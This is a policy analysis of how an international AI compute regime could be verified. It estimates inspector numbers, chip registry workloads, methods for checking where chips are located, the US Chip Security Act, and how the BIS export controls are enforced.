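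One cheaper option is to give each site two resident inspectors who work ordinary hours, like those at American nuclear power plants. This would take 2,000 inspectors for 1,000 sites. They would get to know the staff and the building and could respond quickly to an alarm, but cameras and seals would have to cover nights and weekends.

Keeping inspectors on site constantly makes more sense at chip factories, because there are so few of these facilities. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that fewer than two dozen could make advanced chips as of 2023. A team of 30 at each of 24 factories would require only 720 people. These teams could watch for undeclared shipments of chips out of the factories and chip-making machines into them, which is one of the options Baker describes. They couldn't account for chips companies have already bought, but they could make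 it much harder to secretly stockpile new ones.

Finding and training 10,000 inspectors would be much harder than paying them, and so would persuading companies to let them live next to their most valuable equipment. At the salaries Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for international inspectors, $80,000 to $130,000 a year, their pay would total $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion a year, a fraction of what Anthropic spends on compute in a single quarter.

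### Counting chips and checking what they do

In some ways chips are easier to inspect than nuclear material. Chips are separate objects, so inspectors can count them exactly, whereas they have to estimate how much nuclear material is stuck in a plant's pipes. A difference of 50 chips between the count and the records therefore can't be a measurement error.

Nuclear safeguards are a less useful comparison for checking how chips are used. A state that wants to make a bomb from its declared nuclear material usually has to move that material or change the plant that processes it, and inspectors can look for both. A data center can break a rule on training without moving anything. Shavit points out that a model meant for social benefit and one meant for crime can use exactly the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. An inspector could not tell which was being trained by looking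 at the racks.

Prohibited training can also be completed much faster. MIRI estimates that 1,000 H100s could reach its prohibition threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days. If inspectors used those 12 days as the maximum time between visits, the way the IAEA uses its timeliness goals, they would visit each such site about 30 times a year. At 4.6 days per visit, covering 1,000 sites would take about 140,000 field days a year and 2,700 inspectors. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in three hours, so no schedule of visits would be frequent enough.

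The alternative is to detect violations afterward, from records. Shavit's proposal works as follows.

1. Software built into each chip saves a copy of part of the model in its memory at random times, and records a hash, a short code that identifies that copy.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including its data and settings.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and collect the hashes.
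4. For each hash, the developer has to provide the training record that produced it, and both sides check, on computers they both trust, that the record is genuine.
5. Inspectors then examine the record to see whether the run followed the rules.

A developer who hid a large run would have to hide the hashes on every chip involved, and inspectors need to find only one. When the run uses a small share of the available chips, the number of chips they must examine each year is approximately

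s = 365 × ln(1 / (1 − p)) × aC / (H × (1 − e<sup>−fT</sup>)),

where

- p is the desired probability of detection
- a is the number of operations a chip can perform in a day
- C is the number of chips
- H is the size of the prohibited run in FLOP
- f is the average number of copies each chip saves per day
- T is the number of days after the run within which inspectors want to detect it

Shavit uses a 90% probability, one copy every ten days and a deadline of 30 days. With these values, the formula gives the number of chips to inspect each year as about 885 times the number of prohibited runs that all the chips together could complete in a day. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, inspectors would examine about 770 chips a year to detect runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but about 24,000 to detect runs the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train.

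Shavit also made this calculation for the whole world, assuming 10 million chips that were each three times as fast as an H100. Detecting runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about 232,000 examinations a year. At 1,000 per inspector, that is 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had. The 40 million H100-equivalents in operation today exceed the total Shavit assumed. For them, the same calculation gives about 310 inspectors for a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 30 for 10<sup>26</sup>, and about 3,000 for MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

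These numbers are probably too low because they cover only examining chips and leave out the experts who would check the training records. The method detects only runs of at least twice the limit, and it relies on logging software that today's chips don't have. Shavit also concedes that some chips would have to be exempt, because nobody can reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate models. An owner could hide a prohibited run on the exempt chips.

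Even if the record were perfect, AI inspectors might still have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous. Chemical weapons inspectors seldom face that kind of question. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors only need to establish whether it is present.

### Equipment that could replace people

Most of the estimates above assume that people do the checking. The next table summarizes how much of that work equipment could take over by late 2026, based mainly on Ansari's ratings.

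| Equipment | Work it could replace | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and seals | Guarding doors and racks | Available now |
| Power meters for a whole site | Checking whether a cluster is running | Available now for rough checks |
| Software that recognizes AI training | Some review of activity records | Available if the operator cooperates |
| Chips that prove what code they ran | Some review of code and records | Needs research and development |
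| Chips that count their own operations | Checking the total size of training runs | Needs research and development |

Cameras could reduce staffing the most and the soonest. If cameras watched the exits of 1,000 data centers, and one person at a control center could handle alarms from 20 of them, the regime would need 50 round-the-clock posts, or 250 people, instead of 10,000. The figure of 20 is a guess, and technicians would still have to install and repair the cameras. The IAEA's modest savings from remote monitoring also suggest that the actual reduction could be smaller.

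In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They recommend continuous remote monitoring as the main way to verify an AI treaty. Inspectors would make routine visits only to the most important sites, and otherwise go where the data looked suspicious or a state asked them to. If the monitoring were reliable, this would probably cut the number of visits considerably.

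The IAEA is still working on that reliability. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) asks member states for help with better cameras and a secure way to track containers of nuclear material on the road without an inspector present.

Data centers already have power meters because they have to know how much electricity they use. These meters can show that a cluster supposed to be off is drawing power, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms.

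Software can do better by combining power use with network traffic and other signals. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators trying to fool them. Even at 95% accuracy, an agency that used such software to check 1,000 sites once a week would get about 2,600 wrong answers a year. If these were all false alarms and each led to a visit, inspectors would spend about 12,000 days on them, more than the whole field workload in the original estimate.

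Chips that counted their own operations would be more useful. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari reports an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, it would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Adoption might go faster because the industry is growing quickly. If capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, chips sold before the new design would make up about 15% of total capacity after two years. Even that share would be tens of millions of H100-equivalents, so inspectors would have to keep watching the older chips.

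Another option is to attach monitoring devices to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years. But Baker and colleagues say operators could probably get around such devices until researchers solve several problems, such as predicting how much power a declared workload should use and building server enclosures that reveal tampering. MIRI cites an estimate that less secure versions might be ready in months. These could still be worth installing if inspectors also visited to check them.

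Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion is for operators to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires little data to move between groups, but training a large model across groups would be difficult. Inspectors wouldn't need to identify workloads. They would mainly check the wiring, which takes much less expertise than reading code. The weakness is that developers are getting better at training over slow connections. According to Ansari, startups have already used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

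Chips could also report their own location, which would save some visits, but inspectors would still need other evidence of what the chips were doing.

### Who would take the job?

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. That is about 4 to 40 times an international inspector's salary. AI companies would probably want to hire anyone qualified to inspect them, whereas nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer job options in the private sector.

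The gap matters less for most of the jobs in these estimates. Reading serial numbers, checking seals and comparing a building with its floor plan require care and training, but not a background in machine learning. The inspectorate would need specialists to examine code and training records. If they made up a tenth of the 210 inspectors in the scenario with 1,000 sites, paying each of the 21 specialists $500,000 would cost about $10 million, a small part of the €130 million budget. Paying them $3 million each would use nearly half the budget. An international organization might also find it hard to justify paying some inspectors several times as much as their colleagues.

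Training inspectors could cause more delay than paying them. At the IAEA's recent rate of about 22 new inspectors a year, it would take almost ten years to train 210. Experienced inspectors would also probably have to spend much more time retraining than nuclear inspectors do, because AI changes faster than nuclear technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection procedures to need constant revision, since AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

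Rules on length of service could make the shortage worse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it is already losing expertise as a result. With the same limit, an inspectorate of 210 would have to replace at least 30 people a year, more than the IAEA's course currently produces. One of 10,000 would have to replace more than 1,400.

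## What would it take to keep a registry of AI chips?

A worldwide registry would have received roughly 110 million records about individual AI chips in 2026, nearly all of them about new chips moving from the factory to a data center. Computers could compare most of these automatically, and 46 full-time staff could review quarterly reports from 10,000 sites. Confirming that a chip is at its recorded location is much harder. Timing a chip's replies to internet signals looks like the cheapest way to check, and the US Congress may soon require some kind of location check for exported chips.

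### From the factory to the scrapyard

A registry needs one entry for each chip and a new record whenever something important happens to it.

| Event | What the registry needs | Who has the information now |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Numbers of good and defective pieces of silicon | Chip factory |
| Packaging | The finished chip's serial number | Packaging firm, chip designer |
| Server assembly | Which chips are in which server | Server maker |
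| Sale | Seller, buyer and destination | Designer, server maker, distributor, reseller |
| Installation | Site, owner and main user | Data center operator or cloud company |
| Repair | Serial numbers removed and added | Operator, server maker |
| Move | Old and new addresses, dates | Operator, shipping company |
| Resale | New owner and address | Buyer and seller |
| Scrapping | Proof of destruction | Last owner, recycler |

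The packaging firm is the natural place to create each chip's registry entry. A factory makes pieces of silicon called dies, and some of Nvidia's newer chips combine two of them, so the number of dies isn't the number of chips. The factory would still have to report how many dies passed and failed its tests. Otherwise someone could write off good dies as defective and sell them secretly.

Most of this information already exists, but each company has only its own part. In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. Each sale gives smugglers another opportunity, and the designer may know only the first buyer.

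Cloud companies have the best records of what happens to chips after installation. Ansari reports that, for billing, they already log the type of chip, the hours each customer uses and how the chips are connected. These logs don't cover chips that other companies run in their own buildings. Each provider also keeps its logs to itself, so a regulator could not easily add up what one customer rents from several providers.

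Chips are often hard to trace once they cross a border. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Countries' trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also identifies shipments through Southeast Asia as a likely route for restricted Nvidia chips, along with purchases by Chinese universities.

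A registry could narrow such gaps by requiring both the seller and the buyer to report every sale. If a distributor in Malaysia reported selling 500 chips and the buyer reported receiving 400, the serial numbers would show which 100 to look for. Customs totals in dollars don't identify individual chips. The two reports wouldn't help if the buyer were a shell company working with a smuggler, so someone would also have to check that the buyer has a data center.

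The older alternative was for companies to send employees to watch a production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This was expensive and open to abuse, and would be very hard to do for millions of chips.

Scrapping may be the easiest event to fake, because an owner can report a working chip as destroyed and then sell it. MIRI's draft treaty would guard against this by requiring certified destruction. Repairs leave a similar gap, because a faulty chip sent back by a technician looks like an ordinary shipment and may work again once fixed.

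A new registry would also start with gaps, because it would have to enroll about 30 million existing chips from old sales records and owners' declarations. Smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the owners of those chips are unlikely to register them.

### How many reports and records?

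The simplest part to estimate is the quarterly report from each site. The number of staff needed to review these reports is

P = 4 × S × h / 1,750,

where S is the number of covered sites, h is the number of hours it takes to review one report, and 1,750 is the number of hours one person works in a year. With 10,000 sites and two hours per report, there are 40,000 reports a year and 80,000 hours of review, or about 46 full-time staff. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which might cover 35,000 to 70,000 sites, would need 160 to 320.

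Site owners would probably do more work than the agency. If a site took 16 hours to count its chips and prepare each report, 10,000 sites would together need about 370 full-time employees. Large operators already have inventory software and might need much less time per chip, but a university would have to learn the rules just to report three servers.

Chip-level records are far more numerous. The next table uses a stock of 30 million chips and sales of 13 million in 2026. It assumes that each new chip is sold twice before installation and that both sides report each sale. Those four reports, plus one record each for manufacture, packaging, server assembly and installation, make eight records per new chip. The percentages for repairs, moves, resales and scrapping are guesses.

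| Event | Chips a year | Records per chip | Records a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, from manufacture to installation | 13 million | 8 | 104 million |
| Repairs (5% of stock) | 1.5 million | 2 | 3 million |
| Moves (5%) | 1.5 million | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Resales (2%) | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.2 million |
| Scrapping (2%) | 0.6 million | 1 | 0.6 million |
| Total | | | 110 million |

New chips account for about 94% of the records, and would still account for 85% if repairs, moves, resales and scrapping were all three times as common as guessed. If technicians replaced a whole board of eight chips whenever one failed, repair records would rise from 3 million to 24 million, still less than a quarter of the number for new chips.

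A registry would have to record more scrapped chips as chips age. Owners have scrapped few AI chips so far because most are still new. If the 13 million chips sold in 2026 last five years, the registry would have to record all 13 million as scrapped around 2031.

Quarterly reports that list every serial number would roughly double the amount of data. A regime covering 10,000 sites might include 27 million chips, which would produce about 107 million inventory lines a year. At one kilobyte each, a year's event records and inventory lines would take up about 220 gigabytes, small enough to store on a laptop.

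A registry needs staff to resolve conflicting records, such as when a chip is listed under two owners or appears in a building whose operator never reported receiving it. If each case takes half an hour, the number of staff needed depends mostly on how often records conflict.

| Records that need a person | Cases a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 110,000 | 31 |
| 1% | 1.1 million | 310 |
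| 5% | 5.5 million | 1,600 |

Chip-level records would therefore take more staff than the quarterly reports if more than about one record in 700 needed attention. The table probably overstates the work for a given error rate, since mistakes often come in batches. If a reseller enters the wrong address for 1,000 chips, that produces 1,000 bad records but takes only one phone call to fix. But half an hour is far too little time to investigate actual smuggling. The agency could save the most work by requiring one standard format for serial numbers and addresses from the start.

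### How can anyone confirm where a chip is?

Some records in a registry could be false even if they all agreed with each other. Location verification means confirming where the chips are by visiting them, asking the owner for evidence, or getting the chips to respond to signals.

An on-site audit is the most precise method, since an auditor can find the exact rack, but it is expensive. Checking all 30 million chips once a year at five minutes each would take about 1,430 people, not counting travel, so inspectors would check samples instead. An audit also shows only where a chip is that day, and a serial number on a label is weak evidence. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that companies can pass inspections by showing auditors non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Auditors can guard against this by switching servers on and checking the chips' identities electronically.

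An owner's attestation is a signed statement of where the chips are. It costs a regulator almost nothing to collect, but it is only as reliable as the owner. Even an honest owner may be wrong, for example after lending servers to a partner who moved them.

Software can make an attestation harder to fake. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence lets customers show the identity and location of their chips to US auditors, and uses cryptography to check the chips' integrity. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use the tool. The company said the tool covered over 100,000 data center chips. That is about 0.3% of the 30 million AI chips sold since 2022, although the total includes other companies' chips.

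The method that needs the least trust in the owner relies on the speed of light. It works roughly like this.

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. The regulator calculates the greatest distance the signal could have traveled in that time.

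If t is the time for the round trip and v is the signal's speed, the chip can be at most

d = v × t / 2

from the server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is therefore no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Even a signal at the full speed of light could have come from at most 1,500 kilometers away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

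A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. For this reason, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers the method harder to fake than satellite positioning, although less precise. A separate briefing with the same title, based partly on interviews with seven professors, cites a 2022 study by Kohls and colleagues that found a median error of less than 100 kilometers. The error depends on how many servers are nearby. An error of that size is no problem in Singapore but might be in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border.

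IAPS estimates that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. By comparison, an inspectorate for 1,000 sites might cost €130 million a year. The IAPS estimate covers only the checks, not the work of investigating chips that fail them.

The method has several weaknesses:

- A chip in a warehouse or on a ship has no power and can't reply, so it is hardest to check when smugglers are most likely to divert it.
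- Some secure data centers are not connected to the internet.
- Slow networks can make an honest owner's chip seem too far away.
- Someone who extracts the secret key can put it in another device near the server, and that device can reply for a chip in another country.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes addressing the problem of stolen keys by having the regulator recognize each chip from small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests. A registry would have to tell millions of chips apart, including chips whose behavior changes with age or temperature.

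False alarms could create a lot of work. If 30 million chips each replied to one check a day, the registry would run about 11 billion checks a year. If one check in a million raised a false alarm, and each false alarm took half an hour to handle, three people could do the work. At one in 10,000, the regime would need about 310 people, or 10 if it checked chips monthly instead of daily. The registry could reserve daily checks for owners or routes its staff distrust, since chips in a large, well-known data center don't need them.

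### What the Georgetown study found

The most detailed comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published at CSET in October 2026. They wanted to know whether location verification would help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that enforces export controls. As Feldgoise explains to Tavenner, they concluded that it would give investigators leads by flagging chips that are in the wrong place, and would make smuggling more expensive because smugglers would have to defeat the checks. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

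The study covers physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or the timing of signals ("ping-based location verification"). The study assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also hard to verify or inaccurate.

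This is a bad result for a registry that depends on what owners report. Fleet Intelligence, for example, seems to be mainly inventory software, so it might not be enough by itself under the study's criteria.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated, for each one, what physical inspections and ping-based checks would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario, so the result probably doesn't depend on a single favorable assumption about prices or smuggling.

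However, a method that finds more chips per dollar can still find fewer chips in total. If ping-based checks cost $1 million and found 100 chips, while inspections cost $100 million and found 5,000, the ping-based checks would be twice as cost-effective but would find 4,900 fewer chips. Feldgoise says that ping-based checks have serious limitations and that physical inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicions.

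How thorough the checks must be also depends on their purpose. Feldgoise says the goal of export enforcement is to disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling is impossible. A treaty like MIRI's has a stricter goal, because even 1,000 missing chips could be enough for a prohibited training run. Such a regime would probably use ping-based checks to decide where to send inspectors first, but it would still need to inspect sites that raised no alarm.

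The study recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria. Companies could then choose their method and adopt better video or inventory tools later.

### What would the US Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory for advanced AI chips outside the United States. On December 5, 2026, it was close to becoming law but had not yet passed into law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro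 Case* (2026) reported that the case had made the bill more urgent.

In July, lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other chip measures into the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the package. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

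The version that the House committee approved would require the Secretary of Commerce to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable. It could be ping-based verification or a periodic on-site audit or inventory, and Commerce would decide which options count. Companies would also have to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, or when there was evidence of tampering.

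*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) sets out the deadlines in that version. The dates below apply if the Act becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue the rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
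| Require stronger mechanisms, if Commerce chooses to | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first two steps and one year for the assessment. It also obliged Commerce to require any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas the newer text only permits this. If capacity keeps growing at 2.6 times a year, the world will have about 2.6 times as much AI computing power when the first requirement takes effect, and about 45 times as much by the last date in the table. The dates in the table are deadlines, so Commerce may act sooner.

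The Act would also allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. These records would be the beginning of a chip registry. Rehman argues that Congress should make them compulsory, partly because they could later help verify a treaty.

Such a record would still leave out most of the world's chips. The United States received 78% of the AI computing capacity delivered in the first half of 2026, so chips going elsewhere might number about 3 million a year, including Chinese-made ones that the Act wouldn't cover. If 1% of 3 million chips failed a check and each failure led to a report, BIS would receive 30,000 reports a year. At two hours each, they would occupy 34 people full-time. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, so BIS might struggle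 to read all the reports, let alone investigate them.

### Can companies do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He recalls their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review.

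Foster's account is secondhand. He says Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not answer requests to confirm his account. Still, it fits with Nvidia's announcement, less than three weeks after his interview, that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers. Nvidia already offers software that reports a chip's location, so it is hard to argue that software can't do this.

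The association could still be right about a stricter requirement, because software that works for honest customers may fail against a smuggler with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. The bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and it lets Commerce accept audits instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents audits as the option for data centers without an internet connection. So the first stage looks feasible, but the stronger mechanisms that Commerce might require by 2030 are less certain.

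Some critics worry more about the consequences of tracking than about its feasibility. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that tracking would give hackers new ways to get into the chips. The bill's supporters reply that its text rules out requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. That limits what an attacker could do through features added under the Act, but any new software on a chip can have flaws.

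Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the separate problem that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A registry would therefore need to record each chip's user as well as its location, and users change much more often than locations. If each of 30 million chips changed its main user once a year, that would add 30 million records a year, almost five times the earlier estimate for repairs, moves, resales and scrapping combined.

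Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects to the word "periodic" in the description of audits. If owners know when auditors will come, they can move anything incriminating beforehand. IAEA inspectors make some visits at random times for this reason. The bill neither forbids nor requires random audits.

The risk from predictable audit dates depends on what auditors check. If they only count chips, an owner whose two sites are audited a month apart can show the same 1,000 chips at both. Checking each chip's identity against a registry, as in Shavit's scheme, would prevent this. Predictable dates would still help an owner who wanted to hide undeclared chips or an unauthorized user. Commerce could fix most of the problem in its own rules by requiring short notice and random dates.

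## What do reporting and licensing rules already demand of firms and regulators?

Reporting rules for the largest AI developers take little work to follow. The US government estimated in 2024 that a quarterly reporting scheme for up to 15 companies would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, about the work of three full-time employees. Controls on who may buy chips require far more work, because exporters have to find out who owns each customer and officials have to judge individual sales. The US agency that enforces these controls has about the same budget as the IAEA's safeguards department, yet by one estimate smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

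### The agency behind the US chip controls

BIS controls exports of goods from machine tools to chemicals, so AI chips are only part of its work. It had a little under 600 employees in 2024. Congress gave it $191 million that year and $235 million for fiscal 2026. It has only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2024 one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

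These officers carry out many of the bureau's end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers to confirm that goods are where they should be and used as promised. BIS completed about 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, for all types of goods. The IAEA carries out about twice as many field activities a year, with 275 inspectors who do little else.

Licensing takes up much of the bureau's time. In fiscal 2023 it handled about 38,000 applications, in an average of 38 days each. The number of applications waiting at any time is

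L = r × w,

where r is the number that arrive per day and w is the average wait in days. For BIS that comes to about 4,000. If staff decided 10% fewer applications than companies filed, the queue would nearly double within a year. By mid-2025 exporters were complaining of this kind of delay, with thousands of applications undecided. A small shortage of staff can therefore cause long waits, even for companies that follow every rule.

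### How many chips get past it?

Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled, which is under 3% of the roughly 17 million AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At about $30,000 each, the smuggled chips would be worth about $14 billion, some 35 times the bureau's budget for the two years.

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly. They start with the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, of which there are more than ten. Together these set a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, have then used statistical models to estimate how much smuggling nobody has detected. In its simplest form, the problem is

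T = K / (1 − h),

where T is the total number of smuggled chips, K is the number in known schemes and h is the share that remains hidden. If half is hidden, the total is twice the known number. If 90% is hidden, it is ten times the known number. The same evidence can therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of five, and 450,000 is best read as a rough indication of scale.

A few big customers could also change the total. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At $30,000 each, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips. The suspicions may prove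 wrong, but a bureau with so few officers would probably learn more from investigating one customer of that size than from visiting hundreds of small ones.

Besides end-use checks, BIS finds such cases through trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from industry and companies' own admissions. Much of this depends on work done outside the bureau, so its headcount understates the labor that enforcement requires.

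### What official paperwork estimates leave out

US agencies must estimate how much paperwork a new rule will create. PolicyRisk, an online service that summarizes federal rules, reports several of these estimates for export controls. The largest, in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), concerns three chip plants in China owned by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix, including one that SK hynix bought from Intel. Suppliers could previously ship many goods to these plants under a standing approval, but BIS decided to require individual licenses instead.

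BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also changed how the bureau reviews applications to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the forecast for that change. PolicyRisk's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms* gives a third estimate, for the suspension of a rule that had extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

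| Change | Expected license applications | Expected paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Ending standing approval for three chip plants | 1,000 more a year | 495 hours more |
| Reviewing H200-class sales to China case by case | 100 more a year | 28 hours more |
| Suspending the affiliates rule for a year | 245 fewer | No figure given |

The first two estimates allow 30 and 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but hardly enough to trace a customer's owners, collect technical details and answer officials' questions. At 30 minutes each, a year's 38,000 applications would take companies about 19,000 hours, or the work of 11 full-time employees. BIS alone has more than 50 times that many people. Official burden estimates are useful for predicting the number of filings, but using them to plan staffing for a compute regime would leave it with far too few people.

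A rule that generates few licence applications can still be hard to enforce. The H200 rule was expected to add only 100 applications a year, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the rule's conditions are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the most ambitious attempt to license AI chips worldwide in its last week in office. BIS (2025) set out the AI Diffusion Rule in 41 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It divided the world into three tiers:

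- The United States and 18 close partners, which could import chips with few restrictions.
- More than 100 other countries, which faced quotas.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, which BIS would normally refuse.

The standard quota for each middle-tier country was about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. A buyer could get up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without using any of the quota. Larger projects needed a license or an operator that BIS had approved in advance. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, middle-tier countries could get large numbers of chips only through the quotas or this approval.

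Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two types of approved operator. A "universal" operator, from the United States or certain partner countries, could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries under one authorization. A "national" operator could be from any country not under embargo, but it needed approval for specified locations. Universal operators could put no more than 7% of their AI computing capacity in any single middle-tier country, and no more than 25% in all countries outside the top tier combined.

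The number of licenses would probably have been manageable. About 22% of recent capacity has gone outside the United States, and the same share in 2026 would be roughly 7 million H100-equivalents. If buyers split all of this into orders just above the 1,700 limit, they would place about 4,000 orders. Smaller orders could raise that number, but many of the chips would go to top-tier countries and need no license. At half an hour per application, the official burden would be about 2,000 hours.

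Keeping track of the quotas would have been harder. BIS would have needed a running total for more than 100 countries. It would also have needed each universal operator's worldwide capacity, because a new data center in Texas would raise the number of chips the operator could install in Malaysia. The quotas would also soon have been too small. By June 2026 a single site in Malaysia had more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, twice the standard allowance for the whole country.

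The rule drew 67 public comments. Nvidia and other companies argued that it would push customers toward Chinese suppliers. Some allies objected to the tier they were put in. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so a company in Germany could import chips that a company in Poland needed a license for, even though goods move freely between the two countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes protests from industry and US partners before the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The announcement came two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

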